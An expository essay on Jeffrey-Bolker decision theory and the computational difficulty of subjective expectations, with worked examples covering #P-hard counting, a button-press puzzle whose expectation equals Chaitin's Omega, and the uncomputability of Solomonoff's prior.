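# Subjective expectations under complicated priors: when coherence is too hard to compute

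## Expectations on events and what it costs to compute them

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should fit together and what the agent should prefer as a result. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out one version in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In their theory, an agent assigns two numbers to each event it can think about. The probability measures how strongly the agent expects the event, and the desirability measures how good the agent thinks it would be for the event to be true. Coherence constrains how these numbers relate but doesn't specify how to compute them, which can be the harder part for an agent with limited time and memory.

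An event here is anything that can be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I go for a swim" (philosophers usually say "proposition"). Events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The agent's own acts are also events, so it can have beliefs about what it will do as well as about the weather.

### The averaging rule

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses a swim to explain desirability. "I have a refreshing swim with friends" can come true with or without a cramp, and a swim with a cramp can end in drowning or in nothing worse than a sore leg. The desirability of the swim therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks a cramp is, and the desirability of the cramp depends on how likely the agent thinks drowning is. However finely the agent divides these events, their values still depend on its beliefs.

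The rule that ties the numbers together covers any two events A and B that cannot both be true:

des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Since P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] is the probability of A given that one of the two happens, the right-hand side is an ordinary expectation, conditional on "A or B". Suppose an agent gives A probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and B probability 0.6 and desirability −2. The products, 2 and −1.2, sum to 0.8, and dividing by the total probability, also 0.8, gives des(A or B) = 1. The disjunction is mildly desirable because A is a third as likely as B but its desirability is five times as far from zero.

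C, the event that neither A nor B happens, has the remaining probability of 0.2. Broome adopts the convention that the certain event has desirability zero. The three products of probability and desirability must therefore sum to zero, so the product for C is −0.8 and the agent must give C a desirability of −4.

Finer distinctions add more equations that the agent's values must satisfy. If the agent distinguishes two ways in which A might come about, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, and values the rarer one at 25, then the other must have desirability 5 for A's desirability to remain 10, because (0.05 × 25 + 0.15 × 5) / 0.2 = 10. An agent that can ask n separate yes-or-no questions distinguishes up to 2^n finest cases, and every non-empty set of those cases is an event with its own desirability. Three questions give 8 cases and 255 events. Ten questions give 1,024 cases and a number of events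 that has 309 digits. Jeffrey-Bolker coherence requires that the averaging rule hold for all these events at once and that the probabilities obey the usual laws.

Desirability in this sense is the value of a piece of news, and an act that would be good news is not always one there is good reason to do. Broome discusses near-identical twins in a prisoners' dilemma. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily, while a twin who acts nastily towards a nice one gets 7 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose each gives probability 0.9 to the other's acting as she does. Acting nicely then has desirability 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, although each twin does better by acting nastily whatever the other does. Causal decision theorists, who hold that an agent should weigh only what its acts bring about, count this against Jeffrey's theory. Broome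 replies that the objection applies to the theory as a guide to choice but not as a theory of valuation. Computing a desirability takes the same amount of work on either reading.

### Bolker's theorem

Jeffrey and Bolker started from an agent's preferences among events rather than from numbers. Bolker proved that preferences that meet certain conditions always match some assignment of probabilities and desirabilities. Bolker's *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) gives the mathematics, and his *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) applies it to Jeffrey's theory.

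The theorem requires a set of events closed under "and", "or" and "not", including disjunctions of infinitely many events. Every possible event must also split into finer possible ones, which can always be done by adding another coin toss. The agent ranks all of these events except the impossible one, and the ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. The theorem's two other axioms are more distinctive.

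- Averaging: if the agent prefers A to B, and the two are incompatible, then "A or B" lies strictly between them in the ranking. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" is level with both.
- Impartiality: take incompatible events A and B that the agent likes equally, and a third event, incompatible with both, that it likes more or less than them. If joining the third event to A gives something exactly as good as joining it to B, then A and B must be equally probable, since otherwise the third event would carry more weight in one mixture than in the other. The axiom requires this test to give the same verdict whichever third event the agent uses.

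Averaging is hard to dispute, but Impartiality is less natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* quotes Jeffrey's admission: "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome argues that Impartiality makes sense only to someone who already thinks in terms of expected utility, which is what the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that a postulate in the rival theory of the statistician Leonard Savage has the same problem.

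Given all this, there is a probability measure P and a second measure V, which can take negative values, such that the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when V(A)/P(A) is at least V(B)/P(B). This ratio is the event's desirability, so V is probability times desirability. In the worked example, V is 2 for A, −1.2 for B and −0.8 for C. Both measures add up over incompatible events, so dividing V by P gives the averaging rule.

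Preferences do not always determine unique probabilities and desirabilities, though. By Broome's statement of the uniqueness theorem, if the certain event has desirability zero, we can replace P by P + cV, for any constant c that keeps all the probabilities positive, without changing any preference. Each desirability des then becomes des / (c × des + 1), up to a change of unit. If c = 0.1 in the worked example, the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.48 and 0.12, and their desirabilities change from 10, −2 and −4 to 5, −2.5 and about −6.7. This assumes that no finer event had a desirability of −10 or below, since its new probability would be zero or negative. The preferences are the same, but A, which was as probable as C, is now more than three times as probable. Preferences fix the probabilities only if desirabilities are unbounded both above and below.

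Economists who infer beliefs from preferences alone find this unwelcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce thinks this is how it should be, because reasonable conditions on a person's preferences should not be enough to determine their beliefs.

For computation, the direction of the argument matters more than the slack in the numbers. Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that people who apply decision theory usually go from probabilities and utilities to preferences, while theorems like Bolker's go the other way. Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent already has a complete, coherent ranking of infinitely many events, so it doesn't help an agent that has to produce one. A reader commenting on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post that compares Savage's framework with Jeffrey's, proposes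 taking the averaging rule itself as an axiom, alongside the laws of probability, instead of deriving it from preferences. One then starts from a prior (the agent's probabilities before the evidence in question arrives) and some desirabilities, and works out what else the rule implies.

### Events instead of worlds

Savage assigns utility to outcomes rather than events. A state of the world fixes everything outside the agent's control, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. For his axioms to be plausible, an outcome must specify everything that matters to the agent. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome "I drink lemonade" must also mention the weather and anything else that makes a difference. Taken to its limit, this requirement makes each outcome a complete possible world, and the utility function must give every such world a number. The expected utility of an event is then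 derived from these numbers, as their probability-weighted average over the worlds in which the event is true.

In Jeffrey's theory, desirability is the only kind of value, and it is already an expectation. If every event can be split into more specific ones, no event is specific enough to be a single world, so the agent never has to evaluate a world.

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) bases an argument about computation on this difference. Demski opposes a view he calls "reductive utility", on which worlds are complete physical configurations, utility is a function of worlds, and a program can compute that function to any requested precision from a full description of the world. The last requirement is restrictive because a full description may be infinitely long, and a program that halts has read only finitely much of it. Any two worlds that agree on the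 part it read must therefore receive nearly the same utility. Some simple preferences violate this condition, such as preferences about a button that the agent may press on any day or never.

In Demski's alternative, the agent needs values for the events it can think about and a way to revise them on new evidence. If some function on whole worlds would justify those values, it can be uncomputable without causing a problem, because the agent never evaluates it. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. In a later comment, he acknowledged that he had combined computability with the other two tenets to make several points at once. One can therefore accept that beliefs and desires apply to events and still doubt that this makes them easier to calculate.

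Demski requires revised values to be coherent, and he allows that keeping them coherent can be very difficult. His main example works because its prior is simple. With a very complicated prior, he concedes, "computing the subjective expectations can get extremely difficult". He hoped to make progress with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A reviewer of Demski's essay asked how often an uncomputable utility function has computable expectations at all.

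### Existence, computability and speed

"Extremely difficult" can describe different situations. In one, no coherent assignment exists. For example, if an agent values A at 10, B at −2 and "A or B" at 11, no probabilities can make those values coherent. Detecting such mistakes can also be laborious. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) showed that deciding whether any distribution fits a finite list of stated probabilities is NP-complete, in the sense explained below. An agent with a definite prior and a bounded utility function never has this problem, because its conditional expectations are automatically coherent.

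Those expectations may still be uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate them to every requested precision, however long it runs. If there are finitely many cases, and the probabilities and utilities are fractions, a program can compute the expectation by adding up all the cases. The remaining problem is running time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers have been too quick to leave running time to engineers. He compares the gap between fast and slow methods to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

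Complexity theorists classify a method by how its number of steps grows with n, the length of the problem's description. They count a method as efficient if some polynomial, such as n², bounds the number of steps, and as inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2^n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps and 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. Aaronson acknowledges that this distinction is crude, since a method that took 1.00000001^n steps would beat one that took n^10000 steps in any practical case. He defends it because polynomial methods have so often turned out to be the practical ones.

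P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false in a way that makes the formula true. It is easy to check whether a given setting works, but no one knows a fast method that always finds a working setting whenever one exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as satisfiability, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would show that P = NP, which almost no complexity theorist believes.

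*The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant 1979) introduced the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") for problems that ask how many solutions there are. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak 2007) defines a function f as belonging to #P if there is a polynomial-time program M such that f(x) is the number of strings y, of some length polynomial in the length of x, for which M accepts the pair (x, y). A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in #P, and #P-complete if it also lies in #P. Counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula is #P-complete. It is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any such assignment exists, because one exists exactly when the count is above zero.

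### How counting enters

Suppose an agent's prior on three bits, x, y and z, gives each of the eight combinations probability 1/8. The agent's utility is 1 if "(x or y) and (not-y or z)" is true and 0 otherwise.

| x | y | z | x or y | not-y or z | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | true | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | false | true | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | true | false | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | true | true | 1 |
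| 1 | 0 | 0 | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | true | false | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true | true | 1 |

The expectation is 4/8, or 1/2. The desirability of x is 3/4, because three of the four rows with x = 1 have utility 1, and the desirability of not-x is 1/4. Their equally weighted average is also 1/2, as the averaging rule requires.

With n bits the same sum has 2^n terms. The expectation equals the number of satisfying settings divided by 2^n, so a fast exact method for computing it would also count the satisfying settings quickly. Valiant notes that this counting problem is #P-complete even for formulas that join two-variable clauses with "and" and contain no negations. The formula above has that shape except for its one "not", and allowing negations doesn't make the general problem easier.

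The result is striking because these formulas are easy to satisfy. If a formula has no negations, setting every variable to true satisfies it. If it has negations but still only two variables per clause, a linear-time algorithm finds a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. An agent with this sort of utility function can therefore quickly describe a world in which it gets everything it wants, yet have no fast way to compute its expected utility.

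Degrees of belief can be hard to compute for the same reason as desires. *The Good Old Davis-Putnam Procedure Helps Counting Models* (2011) develops an algorithm for counting the rows that satisfy a formula, and lists computing the degree of belief in a statement given a body of knowledge as one use of such counts. If all the agent knows about the three bits is that the formula is true, its probability for x is the number of satisfying rows with x = 1 divided by the number of satisfying rows, or 3/4. Even leaving impossible events out of the ranking, as the theory requires, can be hard, because deciding whether a long formula describes an impossible event is the satisfiability problem.

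An estimate is often good enough, and the agent can get one by setting the n bits at random many times and averaging the utilities. By a standard bound, about 26,500 draws put the estimate within 0.01 of the true expectation with 99 per cent confidence, whether n is three or three million. Conditional expectations are harder to estimate when the event is very improbable. If its probability is 2^−100, random draws will almost never land in it, and the agent needs the ratio of two tiny numbers, each of which it must know to within a small factor. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that for most of the restricted kinds of formula he studied, approximating the number of solutions is intractable too. He also found classes that allow fast exact counting, and Arora and Barak describe counting problems with good randomised approximations, so the difficulty depends on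 the structure of the case.

### Short descriptions, long calculations

A prior can be "very complicated" even if it doesn't take long to write down. In the n-bit example, the prior fits in one line (all strings are equally likely), and the utility function is a formula that might fill a page. The difficulty comes from how the formula's clauses interact, and it can be moved from the utility function to the prior without changing the description much. Suppose the agent considers all strings that satisfy the formula equally likely and all others impossible, and cares only whether x is true. The utility function is now very simple, but the expectation is the number of satisfying strings in which x is true divided by the total number of satisfying strings.

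Conversely, an expectation can be easy to compute even when the prior has a long description and there are many worlds, if the sum over worlds splits into small parts. Suppose the n bits are independent, each with its own probability of being 1, and the agent's utility is the number of 1s. Stating the prior takes n numbers and there are 2^n worlds, but the expected utility is the sum of the n probabilities.

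One cannot tell whether it does just by looking at the formula. Valiant's main example is the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. To compute it, one picks an entry from each row, no two from the same column, multiplies the entries, and adds up the products for all n! ways of picking. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs in front of half the terms. The minus signs allow cancellations that make the determinant computable in polynomial time, while the permanent is #P-complete even when every entry is 0 or 1.

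Thinking in events saves an agent some work, because it can hold a single number for its overall prospects without looking at any complete string. Suppose that in the n-bit example it guesses that number. The averaging rule requires the guess to equal the mean of the values the agent would give to x₁ and to not-x₁. Each of those must be the mean of two more, and so on through n levels to the complete strings, where the utility is plainly 0 or 1. If the guess is wrong, then somewhere in that tree a value differs from the mean of the two below it, or a string has the wrong value. The agent could check any one of these values quickly, but there are more than 2^n of them.

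## A button that may never be pressed

An agent with finitely many cases to consider can add them all up, given enough time. An agent with an endless future has infinitely many, and *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses a button to show how much harder this can be. Pressing the button is worth 10, whichever day the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. Waiting one more day makes no difference as long as the agent eventually presses the button, but an agent that keeps waiting forever ends up 20 worse off.

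The example comes from a problem in logic. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories, each of which extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound. Such theories can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (1, 2, 3 and so on). Similarly, each agent in an endless line can be certain that a successor will press the button, even though no agent presses it on a day with an ordinary number.

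### Why no program computes the utility

We can write a history as an endless string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. A press on day 4 gives 0001000..., and the history with no press is all 0s.

Suppose some program could compute the utility of any history to any requested precision. Given the all-0 history and a margin of error of 1, it must print a number between −11 and −9 and stop after reading only finitely many days, say the first 1,000. If the agent instead presses the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same 1,000 zeros and prints the same number, but the correct answer is now 10. A program that reads more days before stopping fails in the same way on a later press.

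A program can easily do half of the task by printing −10, continuing to check for a press, and changing its answer to 10 if one occurs. It ends up with the right answer for every history and changes its answer at most once, but it can never report that −10 is final.

Changing how histories are written down doesn't obviously help. One could add a digit at the front, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if not, and read the utility from that digit. Demski considered this in the comments on his essay and noted that it creates a string, 1 followed by only 0s, that describes no possible history.

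### A prior that makes the expectation easy

The agent can avoid evaluating whole histories if it has a probability for "the button is pressed at some time". Suppose it gives probability 0.1 to "never" and 0.9 × 2^−t to a press on day t (0.45 for the first day, 0.225 for the second, and so on). The daily probabilities sum to 0.9, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

Now suppose n days go by without a press. All the days after day n together had prior probability 0.9 × 2^−n, and "never" still has its 0.1. The probability q that a press will come is therefore

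q = (0.9 × 2^−n) / (0.9 × 2^−n + 0.1) = 9 / (9 + 2^n)

and the expected utility is 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10. After three days q is 9/17, and the expectation is 10/17, or about 0.59.

| Days without a press | Probability of a later press | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.900 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 0.529 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.360 | −2.80 |
| 10 | 0.009 | −9.83 |

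These values obey the averaging rule. At the start, a press on day 1 has probability 0.45 and is worth 10, while a first day without a press has probability 0.55 and is worth 6.36, and 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 6.36 = 8. An agent with these values would press the button immediately, because pressing today is worth 10 and waiting is worth less. Demski says the same of the agent in his own version, which starts with probability 1/2 for "never". He offers the example only to show that an agent can update such preferences coherently, and doesn't claim to solve the logical puzzle behind it.

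The agent can do this calculation because it knows how the tail of its prior behaves. Under any ordinary prior, the probability of "never" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n days pass without a press. Here that probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2^−n, which is within 0.001 of its limit of 0.1 after ten days. If the agent could compute the probability for each n but did not know how far it was from the limit, it would not know what probability to assign to "never".

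### Kosoy's random program

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes a prior with this defect. At the beginning of time, coin tosses select a computer program. The button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps, and is never pressed if the program runs forever.

The program is written in 0s and 1s for a universal machine, one that can run any program. Whenever the machine needs another digit, a coin toss supplies it. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the machine can always detect where a program ends. A particular program of k digits has probability 2^−k, and the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1.

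It is easy to sample histories from this prior. To draw the first n days, one runs the machine for n steps and tosses a coin at most n times. The prior is also computable. A program that halts within n steps has read at most n digits, so one can find the probability of a press by day n, written Ω_n, by running the machine for n steps on every sequence of n tosses.

The probability that the button is ever pressed is the sum of 2^−k over all halting programs, where k is the program's length. This sum is Chaitin's constant, Ω. Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, traces it to a 1975 paper by Gregory Chaitin, who introduced it as a concrete example of a random real number. The agent's expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω), or 20Ω − 10, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision.

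### Approaching Ω from below

The obstacle is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could use it to write a program that predicts whether it will itself halt and then does the opposite. Calude and Stay point out in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that a halting program can be recognised by running it, and that the difficulty is in detecting those that never halt.

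This makes it possible to approach Ω from below. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* describes running every program of up to N bits for N seconds and adding 1/2^k for each k-bit program that halts. As N grows, the total rises towards Ω and never passes it, but there is no way to know how far below Ω it still is.

To see why, suppose that some method could find, for any N, a stage at which the total was less than 2^−N short of Ω. Consider a program of at most N bits that is still running at that stage. If it ever halted, it would add at least 2^−N to the total, which would then exceed Ω. So the program never halts. One could therefore decide whether any program halts by setting N to its length and checking whether it had halted by the stage the method finds. Turing's theorem rules this out, so no such method exists.

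According to *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, the number of stages before the first N binary digits of the total are correct grows faster than any computable function of N. Conversely, anyone who could decide halting could compute Ω, so a solution to either problem would give a solution to the other.

The asymmetry affects even a crude question, such as whether the agent's prospects are better or worse than 0. The expected utility is positive if Ω is above 1/2, meaning its first binary digit is 1. If the running total reaches 1/2, the agent knows its prospects are better than 0. While the total is below 1/2, the first digit looks like 0, but *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* notes that such a digit is provisional, because later additions may carry over and change it to 1.

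Some digits of Ω can still be known, even though Ω is uncomputable. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives the first 64 binary digits for one concrete machine (*Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* puts the number at 63). The calculation covered all halting programs of up to 84 bits, and it also required a proof that the many longer programs could not together change the early digits. If Kosoy's prior used that machine, the agent would know its expected utility to within about 10^−18, which is accurate enough for any practical decision. But no single program can compute all the remaining digits. Proof is also limited, because a mathematical theory needs roughly N bits of axioms to establish the first N digits.

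### Why waiting does not help

Under both the simple prior and Kosoy's prior, each day without a press lowers the probability of a press. The agent can calculate the new probability with the simple prior, but not with Kosoy's.

Calude and Stay work through an example with a small machine whose behaviour is completely known. It has eight three-bit programs. Two halt at step 1, one each at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. If one of the eight is chosen at random to control the button, the probability of a press is 6/8 and the expected utility is 5. After five days without a press, six programs remain and four of them will halt, so the expected utility is 20 × 4/6 − 10, or about 3.3. After eight days it is 2, and after sixteen it is −10.

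Somebody who had only watched the programs run, without a full list of halting times, would know much less. On day 8 five programs are still running, and any number of them might halt later, so the expected utility could be −10, −6, −2, 2, 6 or 10.

For a universal machine, the probability of a later press after n days without one is

q_n = (Ω − Ω_n) / (1 − Ω_n)

The agent can compute Ω_n, since it concerns only the first n days. If it could also compute q_n to any precision, for even one value of n, it could compute Ω as Ω_n + q_n(1 − Ω_n), but Ω is uncomputable. So the expectation is uncomputable on every day that the button remains unpressed. The expectation approaches −10 as n grows, because Ω_n approaches Ω, but no program can take any margin of error and output a number of days after which the expectation is within that margin of −10.

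Calude and Stay also point out that assuming a computable probability distribution over running times would remove the difficulty. For any chosen probability, we could then calculate a time T after which a program that is still running has less than that probability of ever halting. The simple prior for the button in effect makes this assumption, because it directly assigns probabilities to the day of the press. In Kosoy's prior, the coin tosses determine the program, the program determines its running time, and nothing guarantees that long running times become rare at a known rate.

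### What a computable utility function guarantees

Kosoy's prior makes expected utility uncomputable only because the utility function depends on whether the button is ever pressed. Any bounded, computable utility function on infinite strings of 0s and 1s has a computable expectation under every computable prior, including Kosoy's.

To find the expectation to within a given margin, we run the program that computes the utility, but don't give it a history. When the program needs the first digit, we split the calculation into two branches, one for 0 and one for 1. We split again each time a branch needs another digit, and close a branch when the program prints its answer. The branching must end because the program has to finish on every history. If the branching went on forever, then by König's lemma some infinite path would never close, and that path would be a history on which the program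 never finished.

The result is a finite list of opening strings, each with a utility accurate to within the margin. The agent multiplies each utility by the probability the prior assigns to that string, then adds the products. It can do this with any computable prior.

Suppose a press on day t is worth 10/t and never pressing is worth 0. After n days without a press, the value can be at most 10/(n + 1), so the program can stop once that bound is small enough. Under Kosoy's prior the agent can now compute its expectation, because the programs it has not yet seen halt can add at most 10/(n + 1) to the total. Calude and Stay construct a computable relative of Ω in the same way, by dividing each program's contribution by its running time.

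### Do agents need uncomputable utility functions?

Kosoy concludes that assigning values to events helps less with uncomputable utility functions than the simple prior suggests, and that much seems right. An agent with a computable utility function can adopt any computable prior and know that its expectations will be computable. If its utility function is like the button's, it must also check that the prior gives "never" a computable probability, and Jeffrey-Bolker coherence does not ensure this.

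In a reply to another commenter, Demski suggests a possible way out. He argues that the probability that the button is ever pressed need not equal the sum of the probabilities that it is pressed on each day. An agent can work with only finitely many of its beliefs, so it could never enforce an equation between one belief and infinitely many others. If only finite sums matter, the agent may choose any probability at least as large as every Ω_n. Suppose Ω is 0.6 and the agent chooses 0.8. Its expected utility starts at 6, and it can compute every later expectation because 0.8 replaces Ω in the formula for q_n.

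The drawback of this freedom is that only 0.6 of the agent's 0.8 probability of a press belongs to particular days. The other 0.2 belongs to a press that occurs on no day, much like the nonstandard numbers in Yudkowsky's note. As days pass without a press, the probability of a later press falls towards 0.2/0.4, or 1/2, and the expected utility falls towards 0 instead of −10. The agent will always think a later press at least as likely as not. Bolker's theorem doesn't permit this, because its continuity axiom covers infinite disjunctions and so requires the probabilities for each day to add up to exactly 0.8. Only someone who adopts the averaging rule and the finite laws of probability without the rest of Bolker's axioms can therefore use Demski's reply.

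Kosoy also doubts that the more general theory is worth having. Theorists don't yet thoroughly understand agents with computable utility functions, and Kosoy thinks they should study that case before looking for generalisations. In a comment on the essay, Kosoy called discontinuous utility functions "strange and poorly motivated" and pointed out that an agent with one may have no best policy. If pressing on day t were worth 10 − 1/t and never pressing were still worth −10, pressing on any day would be worse than pressing a day later, but never pressing would be worst.

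Demski answered that he wants a theory broad enough to include every coherent preference, so that it doesn't exclude preferences people actually have. He admitted that he had done nothing to confirm his hunch that this breadth would be useful. When no policy is best, he would ask for a bound on how much the agent loses. He also suggested that preferences could be uncomputable for a reason other than endless histories. People revise their values by reflecting on them, and if that reflection never ends, there may be no finished function of worlds for a program to compute.

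A different commenter proposed keeping the utility function and simplifying the worlds. If all that matters is whether the agent presses the button, two outcomes are enough and the utility is trivial to compute. Demski replied that the agent sees only whether a press has happened on a given day, so two outcomes cannot describe what it observes. He then added a small daily reward that never outweighs the button, and asked how anyone would simplify that version.

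The proposal also doesn't solve the hard part. With two outcomes, the agent still needs the probability of "pressed", which is Ω under Kosoy's prior.

The button's utility function has a computable substitute, but it changes the preference. An agent might value a press on day t at −10 + 20 × 0.9999^t, and never pressing at −10. For the first hundred days, a press is worth within 0.2 of the original 10. By day 100,000, it is worth hardly more than never pressing, whereas the original agent didn't care about the date. Whether that matters depends on whether anyone really is indifferent to the date over such long spans, and neither Kosoy nor Demski offers evidence about that.

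Another defence of uncomputable utility functions is that agents seldom need to evaluate them. One commenter gave the example of a general who cannot calculate the probability of winning a war but can tell that some actions make victory more likely. An agent that controls the button is in a similar position. Pressing now is worth 10, and waiting is worth less than 10 if "never" has any probability, so the agent can choose correctly without knowing that probability. The defence fails if somebody offers the agent a fixed payment to give up its prospects under Kosoy's prior, because the agent must then compare the payment with 20Ω − 10.

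Demski didn't think the general's example refuted the case for computability. A program can learn rough valuations of this sort, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo does, but it needs feedback to learn them. AlphaGo gets that feedback by scoring finished games, whereas if the button is never pressed, there is never a point at which anyone can score the history.

### "Efficiently computable"

One reader of Demski's essay suggested that "computable" is too weak a requirement. The agent has to compute its own expectations, so they should be efficiently computable. Demski agreed that this was what he had in mind.

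The stricter standard changes which versions of Kosoy's example are troublesome. Suppose the button stops working after N days. The utility is now computable, because a program can read N digits and stop, and the expectation is 20Ω_N − 10. The obvious exact method tries up to 2^N sequences of coin tosses, but sampling gives a good estimate much faster. If each random program is run for at most N steps, the 26,500 draws that were enough for n random bits are also enough to estimate the expectation to within 0.2. Without the deadline, each day's digit is still quick to generate, but sampling fails because the agent would have to wait forever to score a program that never halts.

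Exact calculation can be hard even when the agent knows much about the program. Suppose the agent learns the opening digits, which tell the machine to toss n more coins, use the results as true/false settings for a formula's variables, and halt if the settings satisfy the formula. If they don't, the machine runs forever. Given those opening digits, the probability of a press is the number of satisfying settings divided by 2^n. The agent can compute this probability by trying every setting, so the conditional expectation is computable, although the unconditional one is not. But computing it quickly for every formula would require a fast way to count satisfying assignments, which is a #P-complete problem.

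## A prior over all computer programs

In Kosoy's example, a random program determines only when the agent presses a button. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in which a random program prints everything the agent will ever observe. Coin tosses again supply the program's digits, and the machine prints its output one digit at a time, possibly without end. The prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x:

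M(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print x

Here |p| is the number of digits the machine has read when it finishes printing x. After seeing x, the agent predicts that the next digit is a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where M(x1) is the prior probability of x followed by a 1.

### Why neglect nothing computable?

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which an agent with no preference among hypotheses cannot generalize. An unknown function takes 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs, and the agent has learned that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Of the 19^16 functions that still fit, 19^15 give each possible value of f(0), so an agent that began by considering all functions equally likely has learned nothing about f(0). Most people would guess that f(x) = x, but a cubic fits the three observations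 equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Past success cannot justify the simpler guess without some prior preference, because working out which preferences succeed is itself a learning problem.

Solomonoff's prior, M, favours hypotheses with short programs but gives some probability to every computable one. Suppose a rival forecaster uses a computable method that takes 100 binary digits to specify. M then gives every string at least 2^−100 times the probability the rival gives it. If we score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, M never falls more than 100 bits behind, however long the sequence. M's predictions also converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, if a computable probability distribution generates the data.

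The number 100 depends on the choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that changing the machine can change the probability of any particular string by any factor. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and let the machine represent the information already available to the agent. Another method can then do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This is a reasonable way to choose a machine, but it means giving up on a single prior for everyone.

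### Why the approximation is one-sided

One can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−|p| whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total approaches M(x) only from below, as with Chaitin's constant.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute M. If one could, a second program could use it to print, at every step, a digit to which M gives conditional probability 1/2 or less. The first t digits would then have prior probability of at most 2^−t. But the second program has some fixed length k, so M must give everything it prints a probability of at least 2^−k. These bounds contradict each other once t exceeds k. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

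Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each is a ratio, and a ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of its numerator and denominator rise. Suppose the agent has seen 01 and wants the probability that the next digit is 1. On a toy machine, the calculation might go as follows.

| What happens | M(01) so far | M(011) so far | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program 00 prints 010 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
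| Program 100 prints 011 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| Program 101 prints 01 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Program 101 prints another 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Program 01 prints 010 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Only programs that begin with 11 remain, and their total weight is 1/4, so the true answer lies between 1/4 and 1/2. We can always compute crude bounds like these, but they don't necessarily converge to the answer, because some programs run forever without printing anything. After a long series of observations, the bounds are useless. If M(x) is about 2^−60 and the unresolved weight is much larger, almost any prediction is consistent with the bounds.

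Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate these predictions even from below. If one could, a second program could use it to print 1s until the approximation shows that the next digit is a 1 with probability above 1/2, which must eventually happen because M learns the all-1 sequence. The second program would then print a 0, go back to printing 1s, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should learn it, yet M gives more than half its probability to the wrong digit before each 0. Approximation from above fails too. With no observations, the predictions are M's joint probabilities, which can be approximated from below, so approximating them from above as well would make them computable, and they are not. Conditional probabilities can be uncomputable even when the joint ones are computable.

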